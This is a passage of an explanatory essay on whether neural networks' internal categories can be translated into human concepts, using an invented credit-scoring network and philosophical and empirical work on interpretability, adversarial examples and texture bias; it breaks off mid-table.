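# Whether a neural network's categories can be translated into human concepts, and what follows for explaining credit and recidivism decisions

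## What a network's internal categories are

A neural network is a computer program that learns to sort or score things from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. It can use many old loan files, marked with who repaid, to produce a formula for scoring new applicants. The same methods can label photographs or score defendants by how likely the police are to arrest them again. To reach an answer, a network groups its inputs in ways that nobody designed, and people may have no word for the groups.

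This matters most when a network's output affects a decision about a person. If a lender turns someone down, or a judge keeps her in jail partly because of a risk score, she can fairly ask why, and an answer is of little use to her unless it is in concepts she understands. The question is whether anyone can translate the groups inside a network into such concepts.

People who doubt that a network's categories can be translated into human concepts tend to conflate the claims that these categories differ from human ones, that nobody understands them yet, and that nobody ever could. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs its own argument. For example, nobody has deciphered Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, but that doesn't mean it can't be deciphered.

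### From inputs to a score

A network consists of units, which engineers also call neurons by loose analogy with brain cells. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activation for that input.

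Units sit in layers. The inputs enter at one end, the answer leaves at the other, and the layers in between go by the name of hidden layers. All of a layer's activations together form its internal state. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, writes the whole thing as a chain of functions, each working on what the one before it produced. With slightly simpler symbols:

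f(x) = g_L( … g_2( g_1(x; W_1); W_2) … ; W_L)

Here x is the input, L is the number of layers, and each W is the table of weights that feeds one layer.

An invented example makes this concrete. No lender uses the following network, and its numbers come from no data. It has three inputs, each running from 0 to 1: u is the share of the credit limit that the applicant has used, q is a measure of recent credit applications, and a is the age of the oldest account. There are two hidden units:

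h1 = max(0, u + q − 1)

h2 = max(0, a − q − 0.5)

The score is 2·h1 + h2, and a score above 0.3 means refusal. The example compares two applicants, A and B, with a third person whose value on every input is halfway between theirs.

| | u | q | a | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | refused |
| Applicant B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | refused |
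| Halfway | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approved |

Applicant A has used most of her credit, has been applying for more, and has no old account. Applicant B uses very little of her credit, has hardly applied for any, and has an account as old as the scale allows. The network refuses both, but gives the best possible score to the person halfway between them.

### How training sets the weights

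In a real network, an algorithm sets the weights rather than a person. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers collect examples with known answers and choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, often as the square of the difference. They start from some initial weights and let an algorithm, usually gradient descent, change them in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss on the examples. Then they test the network on examples they held back. If it does badly, they change the set-up, such as the number of units or the size of the steps, and train again.

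One weight of the invented network is enough to show a step. Suppose that some lender had given B a loan and she had repaid it, so that her score ought to have been 0. It was 0.4, which makes the squared loss 0.16. Hold everything fixed except the weight on h2, which is 1. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32. With a step size of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.16 to 0.84, and B's score falls to 0.336. A second step brings the weight to about 0.71 and the score to about 0.28. That is below the threshold, and B gets her loan. (From here on the example keeps its original weights.)

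The calculation used a score, a target and an activation, and had no term for the meaning of h2. The loss depends only on the final output, so it is the same whether or not a hidden unit matches a concept people recognise. Training may well arrive at a human concept if that concept helps predict the answer, but the procedure doesn't require it.

What training rewards depends on the task and on the quirks of the examples. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2022) illustrates the effect of the task. A network can use stripes to tell zebras from horses, but stripes in general don't help it tell one zebra from another. For that, it needs something like a scar or a blurred patch of striping.

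Quirks in the training examples can lead a network to use categories that people would not expect. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a network that answered questions about pictures by inspecting one small patch at a time, which let researchers track where it looked. Asked whether a window had drapes, it went to the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed, apparently because windows with drapes in its training pictures were mostly in bedrooms. The intermediate category, bed, has an ordinary human name, but nobody would have thought it relevant to the question.

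The same article describes a stranger case, from hardware. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, of Sussex University, used software to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The software rearranged components over thousands of rounds and kept what worked. The finished circuit did the job almost perfectly, but it depended on several components that were not connected to the rest. When Thompson took it apart, he found that these components affected their neighbours through small electromagnetic disturbances, which human engineers normally try to keep out. Like a neural network, the circuit was shaped by pressure to produce the right output. The resulting design was alien to engineering practice, but Thompson eventually understood it.

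### Machine categories and human concepts

A representation is a pattern in a network's activations that reliably tracks something about the input and that the network uses to compute its output. In the invented network, h1 tracks how far credit use and recent applications together exceed 1, and the network uses h1 to compute the score. If the weight on h1 were zero, h1 would still track the same thing, but it would no longer be a representation because nothing downstream would use it.

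Philosophers often mean more by "representation." Duede separates a functional sense, in which a representation is a pattern that affects what the system does, from a relational sense, in which parts of a model correspond to parts of the world. He grants that a network as a whole represents its subject, since its inputs and outputs stand for real quantities, but he finds no good general reason to believe that individual hidden units represent parts of that subject. The definition above does not require them to. h1 tracks a sum of two inputs, and that sum need not correspond to anything in a person's finances.

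A machine category is a set of inputs that a network treats alike in its internal computation, whether or not people have a word for it. Whether two inputs are treated alike depends on which stage of the computation one examines. A and B are far apart at the hidden layer, where their internal states are (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), but they receive the same decision. Even this tiny network therefore has several categories at once: the applicants who activate h1, those who activate h2, and those it refuses.

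A human concept is a category that people can recognise, reason with and convey to one another. It need not be exact. Holmberg and colleagues give the example of gold, which people grasp through beliefs about it, such as that it shines or is worth a lot. They note that people can still have the concept when those beliefs are incomplete or false.

The extension of a concept or category is the set of things that fall under it. For the refused group one can state it exactly. A little algebra shows that the network refuses an applicant when at least one of these holds:

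- u + q > 1.15
- a − q > 0.8
- 2u + q + a > 2.8

A meets only the condition on u + q, and B meets only the condition on a − q. Someone with u at 0.9, q at 0.2 and a at 0.9 meets neither, but the network still refuses him because the sum in the last line is 2.9. The network's "risky" group therefore has an exact formula but no ordinary name. "Overstretched" fits A but is absurd for B, and any word that covered both would have to exclude the people in between.

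Translating a machine category means stating it in human concepts closely enough that a person could apply it to new cases and reason with it. Matching past cases is not enough. If the applicants the network refused last year happened to be exactly those who lived in one town, "lives in that town" would pick out the right people in last year's file but would be useless for the next applicant. Translation also differs from designation, which picks out a machine category by coordinates, a label or a procedure without saying what it means, as in "the inputs for which h2 exceeds 0.3".

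By this standard, the invented network's refused group can still be translated, even though it has no name. It consists of people who are using a lot of their credit while asking for more, people with an old account who have hardly asked for any lately, and people who combine heavy use and an old account in a milder form. A loan officer could learn this description in a minute and apply it without error if she had the three inequalities in front of her.

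She could not say, though, why those people belong together or whether quiet customters with old accounts really do default more often. Duede distinguishes between model-directed and world-directed interpretation. The inequalities support the first kind because they specify what the network computes. The second kind requires data on borrowers, to test whether the computation reflects anything true about them.

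### What changes with scale

AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, has over 60 million weights and is small by current standards. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist, told Nautilus that anyone who claims some understanding of the network would need some understanding of those 60 million numbers.

The difficulty starts well before that point. The invented network's two hidden units can each be on or off, which divides applicants into four regions, each with its own linear formula for the score. With the same three inputs and 100 units in its single hidden layer, the network could have as many as 166,751 regions. If it had more layers, units in the later ones would combine the outputs of earlier units instead of inputs such as credit use and account age.

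Designating a category is easy in a network of any size, because all the arithmetic can be inspected. One can always point to unit 4,017 and list the inputs that activate it. But the category may not be translatable into human concepts. A list of 166,751 inequalities is as exact as a list of three, but no loan officer will reason with it. A shorter statement may capture nearly all of it, but we can't tell from the number of weights alone whether one exists.

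A network's categories also depend on its inputs. An image network receives the brightness values of pixels, which mean little individually, and has to build its categories from them, so the word "perception" is close to literal. For credit files and court records the word is a figure of speech, because people have already chosen and named the columns, such as "share of limit used" or "number of prior arrests". Only the network's combinations of these columns can be unfamiliar. This makes translation easier in the cases where explanations matter most, and it is a reason for care in applying results about photographs to decisions about loans.

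### Why a model can be opaque

A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, because it is secret or because it is too complex. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes how Jenna Burrell divided these causes into three in 2016. A company or a government may hide the system on purpose. The system may be open, but only to people who can read code, and most cannot. Or the system may optimise in a very large number of dimensions, which does not match the scale and style of human reasoning.

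Suppose A asks why the lender refused her. The lender might not show her the formula, or it might show her and she might not know what max(0, x) means. In both cases someone at the lender understands the refusal, and A needs either disclosure or help with the mathematics. If the lender's network had 60 million weights, both she and the lender could have the formula and know the mathematics and still not understand the refusal.

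Only this mismatch bears on whether people can translate a network's categories, though it may not be what most often stands in an applicant's way. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* treats deliberate secrecy as the most consequential of the three. Complexity can also serve as an excuse. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that decision-makers control how much technical opacity there is through their choice of algorithm, that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and that useful disclosures are often feasible even for models that resist explanation. A lender who says that nobody could understand its model may be right, but it chose the model and has an interest in making that claim.

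The mismatch covers two kinds of ignorance. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) credits Boge, a philosopher of science, with distinguishing in 2022 between not knowing how a deep network learns and not knowing what it learns. Stein and Raidl similarly distinguish learning opacity, a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training, from prediction opacity, ignorance of which real-world patterns the learned function encodes.

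Stein and Raidl argue that some learning opacity may be irreducible. Training is sensitive to the initial weights and to the particular examples, and each adjustment feeds back into the next. Without those features, they say, networks would no longer learn in the way they do. A permanent gap in our understanding of how a network acquired its categories would still leave open whether people can say what those categories are. The weights of the invented credit network have no training history, yet anyone can work out whom it refuses. Conversely, a complete log of every change to AlexNet's weights would not by itself show what a single hidden unit responds to. Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of learning would help with prediction opacity too, which seems likely.

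## Could a category be impossible to translate?

The invented credit network refuses a group of people that has no name, but a loan officer could learn to recognize them in a minute. Some philosophers and AI researchers think larger networks contain categories that she could not learn however long she studied them. They mean quite different things by this, and some of their claims are much easier to defend than others.

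### Four degrees of the claim

A machine category could resist people in four ways, each more serious than the one before:

- It has no word yet. People could state it in concepts they already have, or coin a term for it, but nobody has. The credit network's refused group is like this, and so is a disease that doctors have not yet noticed.
- People can learn it only from examples. No description gets the boundary right, but someone who has seen enough cases can sort new ones. Most of us know a friend's voice on the telephone in this way.
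- People can designate and manipulate it but not understand it. They can find unit 4,017, record when it is active, push its activation up or down and measure what happens to the output. They still can't say what the inputs that activate it have in common, or sort a new input without running the network.
- People could not even recognise it as a category. Nothing they could observe would give them a reason to suspect that the machine was sorting anything.

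Learning from examples is not strictly translation, because nobody states anything. It does give people a new concept, which serves much the same purpose.

It also matters how long each of these obstacles lasts. Much of the writing on alien categories describes a current obstacle in language that suggests it is permanent.

### How far the authors go

In *Beyond Human*, the philosopher Fazi (2021) considers a network that learns to recognise handwritten zeros. A person might say that a zero looks like an upright oval. The network receives thousands of scans as tables of numbers and finds complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels, which in her view no human would or could have abstracted. She calls the human and machine ways of abstracting incommensurable, a term from Greek mathematics for two lengths that no common unit measures exactly, such as the side and diagonal of a square. She argues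 that two parties can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common, and that people and computing machines have none. The essay ends by suggesting that anyone who opens the black box may find nothing to translate, because people could never have represented its contents.

The appeal to shared experience does not support that conclusion. The invented credit network has no experience of debt or anything else, yet the group it refused could still be described in plain English. The translation depended on whether people could state the group's boundary in terms they already use. This is harder with pixels than with credit files, but the difficulty comes from the format of the inputs.

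Fazi also hedges her claim by saying that no adequate human representations exist "at present" and by adopting a distinction from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made "incommensurable" a philosophical term in the 1960s. Kuhn held that a scientific term with no equivalent in another theory's language may still be open to interpretation, meaning that people can make it intelligible. Modern chemistry has no equivalent of "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released, but a student can learn what they meant by it. Translation as defined above does not require a ready-made equivalent, so Kuhn's interpretation would count as translation. A category that is incommensurable in Kuhn's sense could therefore still be translatable.

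The philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever (2024) describe increasingly strange cases in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. Suppose people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system goes through medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs, and picks out one crucial factor, which is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high atmospheric pressure. The factor may be an undetected disease. Or it may cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category we have, so that we would not know what sort of thing to look for. Even then, the system is dividing things into those with the factor and those without, and people might learn to make the same division from examples.

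Cappelen and Dever's last case is a system that draws maps and is free to improve its own methods. It adopts unfamiliar geometries, mixes spatial with temporal and political relations, and uses symbols whose meaning depends on all the other symbols. Eventually nobody could recognise the result as a map, or as any meaningful representation. Cappelen and Dever use the term "alien content" for meanings that our concepts cannot match. They claim only that AI systems could have such content, and they describe much of their work as exploratory.

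They remark that if a system prints "Lucie is high risk", the English words alone do not establish that the output means that Lucie is high risk. The invented network's "risky" covers applicant B, who has an old account and has used almost none of her credit, so a lender who read the word in its usual sense would misunderstand why she was refused.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts that today's networks have concepts. He thinks they have functional concept proxies, which are parts of a network that play the causal role of a concept in one set of tasks but fail to do so in some task outside that set. His examples include SciNet, a network that learned to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions. Its designers forced the information through a narrow layer of three units. One unit came to track the damping constant and another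 the spring constant, the two quantities that physicists use in the equation, while the third stayed almost idle. Within this task, the first two units played the same role as the physicists' concepts. Boge would still not say that such a network has these concepts, because a concept is linked to other concepts and can gain new links.

The second half of his title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his trainer. Engineers use the name for networks that succeed by exploiting a quirk of their data. An Actually Smart Hans would succeed by using a real and widely valid regularity for which no human has a concept. SciNet's designers could interpret its units easily because they already knew which two constants to plot them against. With data that nobody understands, researchers would not know what to plot the units against.

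Boge calls this problem contingent, and the people in his scenario do not "yet" have the concept. He compares the missing concepts to spin and entanglement, which physicists reached only after a long back-and-forth between evidence and theory. The comparison shows that people can find such concepts, though with difficulty.

Boge rejects the suggestion that networks have alien concepts. Small changes to a picture, sometimes invisible to a person, can make an image network give a completely different answer. Boge says that if a police officer waved through a wanted man because the man had put on a little make-up, it would be contrived to credit the officer with an alien concept. He thinks it more likely that the network has learned a correlation between its activations and certain patterns of pixels, and that the small change breaks this correlation. He may be right about concepts, but the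 patterns of pixels still determine the output, so they are still a machine category that somebody may need to identify.

The strongest claim comes from Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, who write about large language models, networks that learn to predict text. Let M be all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. What remains is

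X = M \ H

and its members are xeno-representations. The authors imagine a single internal feature that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that is later revised" roughly covers all of these, but the feature might track something more exact. Researchers could find it, strengthen it, suppress it and predict the effects, and still have no answer to the question of what it represents.

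The definition of X depends on which concepts are available to people, and people learn new ones. Nobody in 1700 had the concept of a gene, for example. A xeno-representation would stop being one as soon as somebody learned the concept, so being in X does not make a category permanently untranslatable. Pierucci and colleagues also speak of concepts that humans are "incapable of representing". This much stronger idea requires an argument that there is a limit to what people could ever learn. If their paper contains one, it is probably in the mathematical part.

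### The counting argument

The argument compares the number of possible categories with the number of possible descriptions.

1. Take one layer with m units and write its internal state as z = (z_1, …, z_m). Let Z be the set of all possible states.
2. A property of these states, such as "unit 3 is above 0.5", corresponds to a subset of Z, namely the states that have it. The possible properties are therefore all the subsets of Z, which together form its power set, P(Z).
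3. A description in English, mathematics or computer code is a finite string of symbols. With a finite alphabet, one can put all such strings into a single numbered list: first the strings of one symbol in alphabetical order, then those of two, and so on. A set that fits into a numbered list is countable, even if the list never ends. Each string describes at most one subset, so the describable subsets are countable too.
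4. Treat Z as infinite, which it would be if activations could take any real value. By a theorem of Georg Cantor's, no numbered list contains every subset of an infinite set.
5. Some subsets of Z therefore have no finite description.

To prove the fourth step, we list all the describable subsets as D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, and choose a different state z_n for each D_n. We then build a new subset that contains z_n exactly when D_n does not. The new subset differs from D_1 on z_1, from D_2 on z_2, and so on, so it is not on the list and therefore cannot be described.

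Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, N, and these states have 2^N subsets. Each subset has a finite description, such as a list of its members, but the list may be too long for anyone to write or read.

The gap between the number of subsets and the number of possible descriptions looks enormous even for a tiny layer. Ten units that can only be on or off have 2^10 = 1,024 states, which form 2^1,024 (about 10^308) subsets. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^100 (about 10^143) strings of 100 characters. If each string described a different subset, they would describe about one subset in 10^165.

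### Why the count proves so little

The result depends heavily on the choice of 100 characters. Strings of 216 characters, about the length of a longish sentence, would be enough to give each of the 10^308 subsets its own string. With 20 units, the strings would need about 220,000 characters, the length of a short novel. The finite argument therefore shows that an arbitrary category may take a very long time to write down.

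But networks do not use arbitrary categories. Suppose the ten units feed a unit in the next layer that switches on only if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. A standard result on weighted sums shows that, across all possible weights, such a unit can pick out fewer than 10^24 of the 10^308 subsets. Labels of 17 characters would be enough to distinguish all the subsets it can pick out. Pierucci and colleagues say that most subsets are arbitrary cuts or noise, and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses.

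A network with more layers can pick out more complicated subsets, but its weights are still numbers that can be stored in a file. AlexNet's 60 million weights would take up about 240 megabytes at four bytes each. That file, with the rule for running the network, is a finite description of every category the network computes, so none of a real network's categories are indescribable.

The infinite version has another weakness. It shows that every language leaves some subset undescribed, but not that there is one subset which every language leaves undescribed. People extend their languages all the time, and someone could add a name for the missing subset. The argument would then apply only to a different subset, which the extended language still doesn't describe.

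The same counting argument applies to human brains. If we idealise a person's brain in the same way, its states also have more subsets than there are sentences, but nobody would conclude that the person has thoughts other people could never grasp.

Somebody can always describe a network's categories, but it is uncertain whether people could understand them. The file of weights, for example, designates a category perfectly without explaining it. Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish designating a representation from interpreting it. Their central claim is about interpretation, so the counting argument doesn't support it.

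They also propose a way to look for xeno-representations. A candidate should turn up reliably in the same contexts, and intervening on it should change what the model does. The available methods for assigning it a meaning should also give weak or unstable answers, even though the structure itself stays stable. This last sign is only evidence that today's methods have failed. The authors accept that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary human interpretation. So even if the test could show that nobody understands a category yet, it could not rule out that someone eventually will.

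### Davidson's argument

In 1974 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the opposite direction. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* contends that we cannot even make sense of a way of thinking that we could not translate. He had human languages and scientific theories in mind. Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, extends the argument to language models. It runs like this:

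1. To have a conceptual scheme is to have a language. Two schemes differ only if speakers cannot translate one language into the other.
2. Suppose that translation fails completely. To call the other side's noises a language at all, we would then need a test for being a language that does not depend on translating anything.
3. The obvious test is that a language organises experience, or fits it. This assumes some raw content that waits for a language to organise it, and Davidson finds no intelligible account of what that content is or how a language would relate to it.
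4. So a complete failure of translation would leave us with no reason to think that we had met a language.
5. Suppose instead that translation fails only in part. To interpret a stranger, we have to work out what she means and what she believes at the same time, from the sentences she accepts as true. We can only start by assuming that she agrees with us about most things.
6. Where she accepts a sentence that we reject, we can say that she means something different by one of the words, or that she means what we mean and is mistaken. No evidence forces us to choose, so we never have a clear case of a different concept.

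The credit network illustrates the last step. If we saw only that it classes B as risky, we couldn't tell whether "risky" here means something that no lender means by it, or means what lenders mean and the network is wrong about B.

The argument is strong against a category that nobody could recognise as one. If nothing observable could count as evidence of sorting, nobody could have a reason to say that sorting was going on. This doesn't prove that such a category can't exist, because there may be facts for which nobody will ever have evidence.

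The argument is much weaker against a category that people can designate but not understand. Davidson asks for a test of languagehood that needs no translation, and doubts that there is one. For machine categories, we can test whether the network treats the inputs alike in its internal computation. Anyone with the weights can apply this test without understanding the category. Denson himself accepts that there is no translation between a model's internal vectors and the sentences it prints. He does not count this as a failure of translation, because he sees no more reason to say that the hardware uses a language than that a brain's electrochemistry does. So his version of Davidson's argument supports the translatability of the text a model produces, but does not address whether people can understand the categories inside.

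### Replies to Davidson

Cappelen and Dever give two replies. The first is that we might recognise an activity as intelligent, and even see that it consists of sorting objects, without having a category that sorts them in the same way. For example, a seven-year-old who watches her parents go through their receipts can see that they are making two piles by some rule, and that "deductible" is the word for one pile, long before she has a matching concept. A defender of Davidson might object that she cannot tell a strange concept from a mistaken belief, but she would face that choice only if she had a candidate translation. Without one, she cannot identify anything her parents might be wrong about.

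The example shows that a gap can exist and that someone can notice it, but not that the gap is permanent, since the girl will probably do her own taxes one day.

Their second reply, which they consider more important, is that Davidson's method may not apply to AI systems. Depending on the version, the method requires an interpreter to find beliefs and desires, rational action, or knowledge, and AI systems may have none of these. Cappelen and Dever qualify this slightly by noting that people build such systems to serve human desires, so something like Davidson's method might still work through the systems' relations to us.

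This reply raises the question of why we should say that the outputs of a system without beliefs or intentions have any content, alien or otherwise. The two philosophers illustrate the problem with a pet rock. Its owner claims that the rock is saying that it's snowing, and that the position of a rock's quartz crystals fixes what it means. Nobody should accept this, and anyone who attributes alien content to a machine needs a better justification. They answer by looking at what content is for. They imagine an obscure AI system that helps to steer the world economy, and someone who proposes that its outputs stand for probabilities over strategies in certain games. The proposal becomes credible if it helps people assess how well the system guides the economy and how well it adjusts itself to do so.

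Machine categories don't have this problem. A hidden unit's category matters because it affects the output, whether or not the unit's activation means anything.

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi (2025) gives a different argument against Davidson, prompted by her dispute with Denson. She had argued in 2024 that a language model, which has no senses, builds a coherent world of its own and does not refer to the world we live in. Denson objected that nobody could make sense of such a complete separation, because we can spot a model's false statements only if we take most of its words to be about the same things as ours.

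Fazi replies that Davidson misdescribed the people he argued against. Kuhn came to hold that incommensurability is local, affecting groups of related terms but not the rest of a language, and that people who classify things differently can still communicate. Paul Feyerabend, the other philosopher who introduced the idea in the 1960s, thought people could overcome translation difficulties through practice and immersion. Neither believed in the complete breakdown that Davidson's first four steps rule out. Fazi denies that her own view amounts to relativism, and still holds that language models build a representational world within themselves.

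Her point about Kuhn succeeds against the first half of Davidson's argument, because someone who thinks translation fails in places can accept that it never fails completely. But the point also weakens her earlier essay. If incommensurability is local and immersion can overcome it, it gives no reason to expect that people who look inside a neural network will find nothing to translate.

If translation fails only locally, Davidson's last step still applies, and an interpreter has to choose between attributing a strange concept and attributing a mistaken belief. That choice may be difficult with human strangers, but an investigator can test a network on as many invented cases as she likes, which no interpreter can do with a stranger. The credit network refuses every applicant whose value for account age exceeds the value for recent applications by more than 0.8, regardless of the rest of the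 file. A single mistake about B would not produce such a regular boundary. Once the investigator knows the boundary, she can predict whom the network will refuse without deciding whether it has an odd concept or a false belief.

### Which degrees survive

People can grasp categories they have no word for, and categories they can learn only from examples. The first kind certainly exists in networks, since the credit network, which has two hidden units, has one. The second kind very likely exists too, because people already have plenty of such categories and nothing in training favours boundaries that are easy to put into words.

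No category would be unrecognisable, at least in networks that people can inspect, because anyone who has the weights can check which inputs a network treats alike. Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that outputs strange maps. Its designers could vary the inputs and record which ones changed the map, even though people might well fail to see what it was a map of.

That leaves categories that people can designate and manipulate but not understand. There are plainly some that nobody understands yet. Neither shared experience nor the counting argument supports the claim that nobody could ever understand them, and Davidson's argument does not refute that claim.

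A better case for impossibility rests on human limits. Suppose that a category's boundary takes 166,751 inequalities to state, the figure given earlier for 100 hidden units, and that no shorter statement comes close. Reading the list aloud at ten seconds per inequality would take more than 19 days without a break, and nobody could hold the result in mind and reason with it. Creatures with our memory and lifespan could never translate such a category. It need not be alien in any deeper sense, because each inequality might involve only familiar quantities, such as credit use and the age of an account.

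The case holds only if no shorter statement is close enough. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between a language model's categories and ours, because the model learns from human-written text, but they see no reason for the overlap to be complete. Only measurements on trained networks can show how much of a network's sorting falls outside it.

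## Where networks and people see differently

Most measurements of the gap between machine categories and human concepts use pictures, because an experimenter can show the same picture to a person and a network and compare their answers. Experimenters have found many pairs of pictures that look nothing alike to people but that a network treats alike, and many pairs that people can't tell apart but that a network treats differently.

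### Pictures that only a network recognises

In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune started with random images, changed them at random, and kept the changes that raised a neural network's score for some label, such as "lion". After many rounds some of the pictures still looked like television static, yet the network labelled them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. A second method, which favoured regular patterns, gave less puzzling results. For example, one network labelled yellow and black stripes "school bus".

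This is partly because such a network has to divide 100% among a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "none of these". In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone put people in a similar position by showing them the pictures and asking which of two labels a machine had given. People picked the right one about three-quarters of the time, and still beat chance when the alternative was the network's second choice. Zhou and Firestone argued that people can separate what a picture looks like from what it is, whereas the network has only one answer for both. Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers replied in 2020 that the agreement was much weaker and more variable than this suggested, and depended on which pictures and alternatives people saw. Zhou and Firestone's argument is convincing for the stripes but much less so for the static.

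Jenelle Feather and colleagues ran a more systematic test in 2023. Metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same colour to people, and Feather's team made the equivalent for networks. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one layer, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations there. The later layers receive almost identical numbers from both pictures, so the network gives them the same label, and they belong to one machine category in the sense used here.

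People then sorted the metamers into everyday categories. They mostly succeeded with metamers matched at an early layer, but often did little better than chance with those matched at a late layer. Other networks often failed on the same metamers. Much of what a late layer doesn't distinguish is therefore specific to that network, so networks don't all share one way of seeing that people lack.

### Changes that only a network notices

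An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly to alter a network's output. In a well-known case from 2014, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99% confidence after a change too small for people to see.

Changes too small for a person to see can add up to a large change in a unit's output. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. A unit might add them up, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every value then moves by 1/255, the smallest step in a common image format, in whichever direction raises the sum, the picture looks the same to a person, but the sum rises by 10,000/255, or about 39. That is as much as turning 39 pixels from black to white.

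Many researchers took such cases for malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes exploit patterns that really do help to classify pictures. They call any function f from a picture x to a number a feature. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the right label on average:

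E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful under the worst permitted small change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct label, but small, deliberate changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only predictive usefulness, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint pattern of pixels that predicts equally well.

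To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.
2. Pick another label at random, say "cat".
3. Change the pixels slightly until a standard network answers "cat".
4. File the picture, which still looks like a dog, under "cat".
5. Train a new network on pictures made in this way, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

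The new network got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, against 95.3% for a network with normal training and 10% for guessing. A little visible information might have leaked into the new labels, so a second version of the experiment is stronger evidence. It gave all pictures from the same category, such as dogs, the same wrong label. Relying on what a person could see in the training pictures would now lead to wrong answers, yet the network still scored 43.7%. On a larger set of photographs, networks trained on the two versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%.

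In adversarial training, engineers train a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network trained this way. A network given ordinary training on this set was much harder to fool. Feather's team likewise found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though it did not remove the gap between people and networks.

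The experiments establish that there are useful patterns people don't notice, but these patterns may still be related to human concepts. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Some adversarial examples don't depend on non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit a weakness in one particular set of weights.

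The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of the odd patterns may be artefacts, by-products of how a network processes pictures, and that artefacts can still carry real information. For example, a siren's pitch drops for a bystander as an ambulance passes, even though the siren itself has not changed, and someone who understands the effect can use it to estimate the ambulance's speed. On this view, researchers would have to learn how a pattern arises before they could know whether it carries information about dogs. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, takes the evidence as a whole to mean that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

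### Shape against texture

Another difference between networks and people seemed easy to describe, unlike non-robust features. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to four convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories.

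The researchers counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

The training pictures were largely the cause. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs, so outlines were often unnecessary. When the team repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, the share of ResNet-50's answers that matched shape rose to 81%.

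Later work has weakened the original finding. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture also filled the background, which gave texture more weight. They also point out that people answered by clicking icons that showed outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

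Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They disrupted overall or local shape by cutting pictures into 9 or 36 tiles and shuffling them, and they removed texture by smoothing the pictures. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each observer kept. CLIP is a model trained on pictures paired with captions.

| Observer | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
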